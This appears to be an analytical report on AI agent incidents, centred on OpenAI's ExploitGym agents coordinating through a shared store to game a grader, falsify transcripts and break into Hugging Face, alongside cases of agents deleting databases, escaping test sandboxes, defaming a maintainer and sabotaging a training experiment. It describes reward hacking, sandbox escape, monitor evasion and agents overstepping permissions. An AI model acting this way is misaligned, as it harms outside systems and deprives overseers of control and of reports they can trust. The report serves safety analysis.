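On August 26, OpenAI published its findings, and three outside researchers who had spent six days in its offices published theirs. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

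### A test with one shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") as proof that it broke in. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. OpenAI runs the test to find the limits of what a model can do, so it had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with hacking.

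Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let all of them fetch it from one internal store. Agents discovered they could leave text in the store for other agents to read. They later exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet.

### From a request for help to an attack

The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

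Wijk and colleagues found that the early messages were mostly about valid solutions, although working together already broke the rules of the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have passed, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

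By July 10, most messages were about how to fool this imagined check. Some agents tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, while others looked for ways to alter their transcripts or interfere with the grader. As with the AI Village's false claim about Heifer, agents kept building on a belief that they had stored in a shared channel. This belief, however, came from a credible outside text. Outside text usually helps keep an agent on course, but this one described a different version of the test from the one OpenAI was running.

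On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Many agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to get internal files from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

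According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

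The 90% figure covers only agents that were already on the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of OpenAI's test agents used the board, and at most 3.5% joined the attack. An agent was therefore unlikely to find the others, but very likely to go along with them once it had. Testing agents one at a time could show how often they look for such a channel, but not what they would do after finding one.

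### Impossible tasks and long runs

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. If so, models must have "solved" some impossible tasks in an unintended way, and the 22% understates how many agents had no legitimate way to succeed.

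Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may generate while working through a problem. OpenAI set these limits, some far beyond what its products allow, so the pattern is better evidence than if the agents had chosen how long to work. But it doesn't show that the agents drifted, because an agent with the same small chance of finding the board every hour would also be more likely to find it in a longer run.

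Impossible tasks also caused trouble outside hacking tests. On May 8, in a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open. It tried to break through the software store to reach them. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but says occasional faults are hard to avoid in training at this scale.

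Production pipelines have similar cases, such as an insurance claim that requires a record nobody kept. An operator can't remove them all in advance, so what the agent does when it gets stuck matters a lot. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and they very rarely considered asking for help. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none where it did so. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others treated the board as the authority to consult.

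Giving the agents an acceptable way to stop might have helped, as it did when Opus 4 instances talking to each other could end the conversation. OpenAI is now training models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely, but it hasn't yet shown that this would have kept the agents off the board.

### What resets and staff missed

The July board was not the first. The table shows how the earlier one developed and what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage.

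| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents, in a training run | |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the software store | An internal team noticed an agent using the board and getting online |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
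| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the messages |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new board | Staff restarted the hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected the attack with the test |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led staff to the agents, and they stopped the tests |

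On June 27, the people checking the alert saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but they misjudged the problem and let the run continue. On July 5, the security team found that agents had taken over the store, but the response leaders did not understand what the messages meant. They fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests.

The new board appeared two days after the wipe. OpenAI notes that the model whose agents set it up had been in training while the earlier board existed. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned. If a company keeps training a model on work that includes misconduct, the next version can repeat the misconduct even on a clean system.

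Smaller resets also had little effect. Sometimes a sandbox returned to an earlier state and the agent lost its memory of recent work, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages it had written but did not remember, and others began storing backups of their notes on the board. Some tried to trigger resets on purpose, hoping to replace the program they had to attack or erase an incriminating part of the transcript.

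Work on the board also continued after individual runs ended. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This new agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its practice of signing messages to prevent impersonation.

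The text could also reach a different model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on July 19 in which another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to make itself an administrator.

This looks like drift that built up in the channel more than in any single agent. Agents that reached the board on July 11 joined the attack quickly, without going through the three days of discussion that led to it.

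### Escalation among peers

The messages may have passed on goals as well as information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from each other as one of four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. For example, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

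A second agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others gave up their own chances of success under pressure. Some experiments could ruin the run of whichever agent tried them, so coordinating agents sent recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. One agent with a very large budget left worried that ending its run early was a bad trade, but agreed after others urged it on. Like the shop manager who started strict and gave way to Claudius, these agents dropped an objection after a message from another agent.

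The other agents might instead have joined because they saw a new opportunity, without any persuasion. The timing gives this some support, since participation jumped after one agent showed that it was possible to get files from Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

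| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

In the reasons they wrote down, agents mostly expected to gain something, and only a minority mentioned other agents' requests or needs. But an agent that joined partly because hundreds of others had done so might not have mentioned it. The group had also shaped the expected gain, because agents learned on the board that they needed to get past a stricter grader.

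Agents sometimes restrained one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another, which had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent complied. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. As with Doug and Mira in *Agents of Chaos*, caution could spread through messages, but it rarely changed the course of the attack.

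The attack did not look much like self-talk. Agents expressed great excitement at finding the board, but Wijk and colleagues report no slide into spiritual themes or endless thanks. The agents kept doing technical work, but their goal changed. One wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Someone looking for symptoms of self-talk in these messages could have missed the problem.

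### Habits learned in training

The agent that tried to break through the software store on May 8 could not have been influenced by messages from other agents, since the first one was sent four days later. This suggests that the tendency to try this came from training and that the message board mainly spread it.

OpenAI blames reward hacking and found examples of it in a review of past training runs. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time and was rewarded for this too.

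Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In the same run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It believes the improvised channels grew out of this collaboration training, which gave agents an official tool for messaging each other.

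The agents' deception fits the explanation that they had learned to earn a score. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, parts of the record were false, although the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning about tampering was always aimed at the automated grader, and reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak.

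It is harder to explain why agents that had learned to seek reward would risk their own tasks to help others. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the grader would fail them for it. An agent that had designed one of the risky experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the danger to its task greater than the benefit. But agents also shared most of their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain this, but training that also rewarded collaboration might.

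OpenAI's account of the agents' motives has shifted. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Later evidence suggests that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were more interested in the grader than in the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. A company that tried to prevent a repeat by locking away the answers would remove only one motive, because the agents would still have a reason to find out how they were being scored.

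If training was the main cause, a developer could easily detect the habit by giving single agents impossible jobs and watching what they try. That test would miss most of the risk if the main cause was the agents' influence on each other. I think the evidence favours a combination, in which training gave the agents the inclination and the board made it far more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even running for a very long time.

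### A test without production safeguards

OpenAI emphasises that the test lacked most of the safeguards its products have. OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that block hacking requests, and it used a short generic prompt instead of the Codex prompt, which tells the model to stay within bounds. No second model reviewed risky commands. OpenAI also did not run its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning, on these tests.

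After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned target during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall below 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some transcripts from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

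This is the best evidence so far that a harness can suppress misconduct that appears in a laboratory, and it supports the view that a rate measured in research conditions can't be applied to a product. But the results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs. It also calls the harness Codex in one place and ChatGPT in another. "Can fall" may describe the best case rather than the average, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

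A hundredfold reduction in the rate might not reduce the harm a hundredfold. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. But a single agent found the credentials and the weakness that gave access to Hugging Face's servers, and another had started the board. Seven agents might achieve nothing without hundreds of helpers, or one of them might find the same way in. OpenAI does not report a re-run in which agents in the production harness could read a board full of instructions from their peers. The new prompt might keep a lone agent within bounds but have less effect once another agent posts an instruction such as "GO".

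The automatic reviewer is well suited to catching this kind of misconduct, because breaking into a server, unlike a gradual loosening of standards, involves distinct actions that look dangerous on their own. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour by studying the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they had let the run continue.

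About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5%, or roughly 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. According to OpenAI, one of these agents reproduced a method of running code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. The Sol agents ran without the usual classifiers, but they had the same weights as the product.

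Sol's 5% share of the agents that joined is weak evidence about which model was more inclined to misbehave, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it started on each. If 5% of all the agents ran on Sol, they were as likely to join as the prototype's agents. If half ran on Sol, the prototype's agents were about 19 times as likely to join.

Customers also vary in how many of the safeguards they keep. A company that builds its own harness writes its own prompt and may not use an automatic reviewer, so the re-runs are better evidence about OpenAI's own products than about other systems built on its models. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not limited to one model or laboratory.

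### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they studied mainly July 7 to 13, so their findings don't cover the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Their agreement with OpenAI barred them from examining how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The evidence on training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

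The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the attackers. They made errors that took time to discover, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacker disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. If its summaries were too charitable, this would most weaken the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

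OpenAI could redact the published text, and the researchers say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their wording. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to them except where noted.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs, but a company that relies on transcripts to check its agents would still need to know which copy it can trust.

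The most important gap in the evidence on drift is the choice of transcripts. Apart from an early selection made by searching for signs of the intrusion, the transcripts come from agents that used the board, so the researchers could not compare those agents with ones that never found it. OpenAI presumably has transcripts from many of the others, including some with the same unsolved tasks and equally large budgets. If those agents also broke out of their sandboxes or attacked outside systems, training and impossible tasks would explain most of what happened. If they mostly kept trying or gave up, contact with other agents would explain the difference. Even that comparison could mislead, because the agents that found the board may have been the ones already looking for a way to cheat.

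## Harm reported from deployed agents, and how it could spread across copies

The Hugging Face attack happened in a test that lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. Agents in ordinary use have done damage too. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, one agent usually acted alone and did the harm in a single step. Only one of these cases gives much reason to suspect drift.

### Damage in ordinary use

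In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change production software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later wrote to Lemkin that it had panicked over empty query results and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

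The agent's explanation that it panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because an agent explaining its actions afterwards is generating new text. Compaction could have removed the freeze from the agent's context, as in Chen's experiments, but this is speculation. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which helps whatever the cause was.

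An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, on April 24, 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) explains that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed.

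The backups were on the same volume, and Railway's interface let one call delete everything without confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed these surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane's customers depended on the months of data that were lost. The company eventually recovered the data. No other instance took part in either deletion. A reminder of the agent's goal would probably have done little for PocketOS, because the agent was still trying to finish its job when it deleted the volume. A confirmation step would have given a person the chance to stop it.

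In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum, and the agent posted an answer there without permission. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they should not have seen, according to The Decoder. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Because the forum was a shared channel, another agent with permission to change access settings could have acted on the same post within seconds.

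Exchanges between instances played a part in one real attack, but people directed them. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split the attack into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other Claude instances. The attack got past safeguards without any drift because each instance saw too little to recognise it.

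### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Drift is most plausible in a case that began when Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its anonymous owner had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and write a blog. The owner's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually told it to handle the comment without asking.

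Rathbun could edit its own personality file, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down or let humans intimidate it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers two ways the file could have become so combative.

- The owner may have written it that way. Several lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, and the owner has a motive to play down any responsibility.
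- The agent may have written it over many edits. The file invited changes, many lines read like AI text, and the owner claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on.

The second account would be drift in the full sense, since each session would have started from text altered by earlier sessions. Posts by other agents could have contributed. But the file also told the agent to notify its owner of any change, which makes unnoticed edits somewhat less likely. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The 75% covers both accounts of the file, so the odds that drift was responsible must be below 75%.

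Dated copies of the personality file would have settled the question, though even a complete set might not have shown which model made a given edit, because the owner switched between models from several companies. The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, so the damage to Shambaugh's reputation was real.

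### Incidents in testing

The break-ins that made news after July 2026 all happened during tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's disclosure led other organisations to search their own records or report what they had found.

| Who disclosed it | Models | What happened | Exchanges between instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Internal prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents worked through a message board |
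| Anthropic, from July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early Opus 4.6, an internal model | Four cases of unauthorised access to real systems | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 4 | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet | One agent left messages and accounts that later agents used |
| Meta, August 6 | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service | None mentioned |
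| Google, by October 1 | Gemini | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped | None mentioned |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that one instance can cause harm without help. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems.

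Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that the attack would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated and never reconsidered. When Anthropic showed separate instances each result from the run on its own, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. This looks like a form of drift in a single context, with each step making the next easier to justify. The run was also long, like the others, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

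The comparison can't show whether the cause was the model's accumulated reasoning or the prompt's claim that the internet was unavailable, because the separate instances had neither. A better test would give fresh instances the prompt and the results without the model's reasoning. If they then recognised the real internet, the accumulated reasoning would be the cause, and shorter runs would help. Otherwise, an accurate prompt would help.

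When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into treating it as if nothing real was at stake. A company that gives a reviewing model the working model's explanation along with the evidence risks passing on the working model's mistake. The action-blocking classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

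The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed agents internet access during testing. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

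The 21% can't be treated as the rate for independent copies, because one agent's misconduct could have made misconduct by later agents more likely. That agent publicly offered to collaborate on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. This influence did not require the agents to exchange messages, because later agents could find the text and accounts the first one left behind.

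Anthropic, Meta and Google were all using the same testing company, Irregular. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" environment problem as Anthropic's, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model internet access. According to Willison (2026), Google's model guessed passwords or used exposed credentials but ended each intrusion once it found that the company was real. One supplier's environment helped models from different developers fail in similar ways, although some carried on longer than others. Buying models from several companies does not fix a problem in an environment they share.

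### What usually goes wrong

Gradual drift falls in the middle of the list in taxonomies of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three families. A little over two fifths of the failures come from specification and system design, such as when an agent disobeys the task's requirements or doesn't know when to stop. About a third are coordination failures, such as when an agent ignores what another has told it. The rest are checking failures, where the system stops too early or verifies its work badly.

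Task derailment, in which agents wander from the objective, is the failure type closest to drift and accounts for about 7% of the total. Repeating steps is more than twice as common, at around one in six, and is more like the loops in self-talk than like growing misconduct. These shares measure how common each type of failure is, not how much harm it does. They also come from older models on fairly short jobs such as coding, where slow drift had little time to develop.

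The same families fit the incidents, though most have more than one cause. At PocketOS, a token for one purpose also allowed deletion, which is a specification problem, and deletion required no confirmation, which is a checking problem. Anthropic's tests had a false statement in the prompt and no list of permitted targets. Coordination was central only in the Hugging Face attack, the AISI runs and the spying campaign. Drift is a plausible cause of Rathbun's personality file and, within one run, of Mythos 5's fixed belief that it was in a simulation. Drift also built up on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

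### Slow drift is easy to miss

These counts understate drift because people notice a deleted database within minutes but may never notice a slightly lower standard. Suppose an AI agent that processes insurance claims wrongly approves 5% of them in spring and 6% in autumn. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, the company would have to recheck about 8,000 claims from each season. Few companies would do that unless they already suspected a problem.

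Even dramatic incidents can go unnoticed. The first two organisations Anthropic reached about its break-ins had not detected them. Anthropic's own search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a set containing the Opus 4.6 case, which happened in January and was discovered in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. This was a sensible way to look for break-ins, but Claude did not review the other 98% or so, which would have included transcripts of any agent whose judgement slipped while it worked offline.

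News reports have their own biases. Journalists can report what a founder posts after a disaster, but the founder may prefer to blame a supplier. Part of the story may also come from the agent's own account. Like the accounts of trial deployments, news reports leave out uneventful sessions, so they can show which failures are possible and how they happen, but they can't show that drift is rare.

### From one failure to many

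An agent that deletes a database harms one company, and backups often limit the damage. The same mistake is much more dangerous when many copies of the agent can make it, something they share triggers it in all of them, the action can't be undone, and people respond slowly.

The effect of sharing is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive act on any day. If they are independent, they cause about one act a day on average, and none on about 37% of days. If they are fully correlated, either all of them act on a given day or none does. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

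1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%

Between these extremes, a trigger that all copies share might appear on one day in 100 and give each copy a 1% chance of acting. The daily chance for each copy is still 1 in 10,000.

| Relation between the copies | An ordinary day | A year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About one act | About 365 acts, spread out |
| Shared trigger, one day in 100 | No acts | About 100 acts on each of three or four days |
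| Fully correlated | No acts | 96.4% chance of none, 3.6% chance of 10,000 at once |

All three cases average 365 acts a year, but they require very different preparation. A company that can restore 20 databases a day would repair the independent failures as they occurred. After a correlated failure, it would need 500 days to restore all 10,000.

Correlation between copies also makes a good safety record less informative. A year without an incident across 10,000 copies would amount to 3.65 million copy-days of evidence if the copies were independent, but only 365 observations if they were fully correlated. In the fully correlated case, ruling out a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of an incident with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

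Real copies probably fall between full independence and full correlation, and in some situations are close to fully correlated. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had objected to a training experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them, for example by replacing a data file with zeros. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in two runs.

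Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke such failures, so we shouldn't expect a rate of 19 out of 20 in deployment. But their result shows that one kind of input can make nearly every copy of a model misbehave, even if the model very rarely misbehaves overall.

### The argument about correlated failures

Anderson argues that developers and outside testers underestimate this problem. In Anderson's view, goals that appear only in certain contexts can be dangerous, because when one instance goes wrong in a context, others are likely to do the same. Many older accounts of AI risk describe a different danger, an agent that secretly holds a bad goal in every situation. Evidence that a model has no such goal would not rule out the danger Anderson describes.

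The correlation could arise in two ways. Agents could pass ideas to each other through messages, as they did on OpenAI's message board. Or many agents could read the same environment, such as a laboratory's main code repository or a popular website, and something in it could mislead them all. The second route needs no conversation, so a company could block every message between its agents and still be exposed. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family.

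The evidence for spread between agents is weaker than the evidence for common causes. Anderson acknowledges that the agents on the OpenAI board may already have been inclined to cheat, and cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which bad ideas that spread between agents were easy to contain. The claim that groups of agents will drift towards more ambitious goals is even more speculative. The argument is that agents with bigger aims need more help and so recruit more agents, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face stayed focused on their test.

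Training is a better-supported common cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not do so to the same degree. When Anthropic stopped to check its training tasks that spring, it flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating and broken instructions. A flaw that survives such checks goes into every instance that customers run.

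### Authority and response time

Correlated mistakes need not be catastrophic if each can be undone. If ten thousand agents drafted a bad report on the same day, the only harm would be a lot of wasted time. But if they had the permissions of the agent in the PocketOS incident, they could delete the live data and the backups together. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's records of tool calls, but it matters more whether many copies hold the same dangerous permission at once.

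People have to respond fast enough to stop the copies that have not yet acted. The agent at PocketOS completed its deletion in nine seconds. AISI contained its incident within roughly an hour of the alert, which is quick for people, but the activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI took weeks to recognise how serious its warning signs were, and the company accepts that these "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Staff at AISI and OpenAI had hours or weeks to work on the problem, but if many copies deleted data at once, the damage might be done before anyone had read the first alert.

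Drift could contribute to such a failure in two ways. First, copies of a model share its biases, so their separate runs would tend to drift in the same direction, but at different times and only until each run ended. Second, a shared memory file removes both limits. If the file loosens the rule about when to delete records, every copy that reads it starts the day with the looser rule, and the first ordinary request that meets the new condition could trigger deletions by all of them.

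Companies could reduce this risk by releasing revised memory files in stages, as they already do with software updates. If 100 of the 10,000 copies received a revised file first, a failure it triggered would reach 1% of the copies, provided that staff noticed it before the others received the update. A one-day wait is probably enough to catch deleted databases. The wait might have to last for months to catch a loosened standard like the insurance agent's, because staff would have to recheck thousands of claims to detect it.
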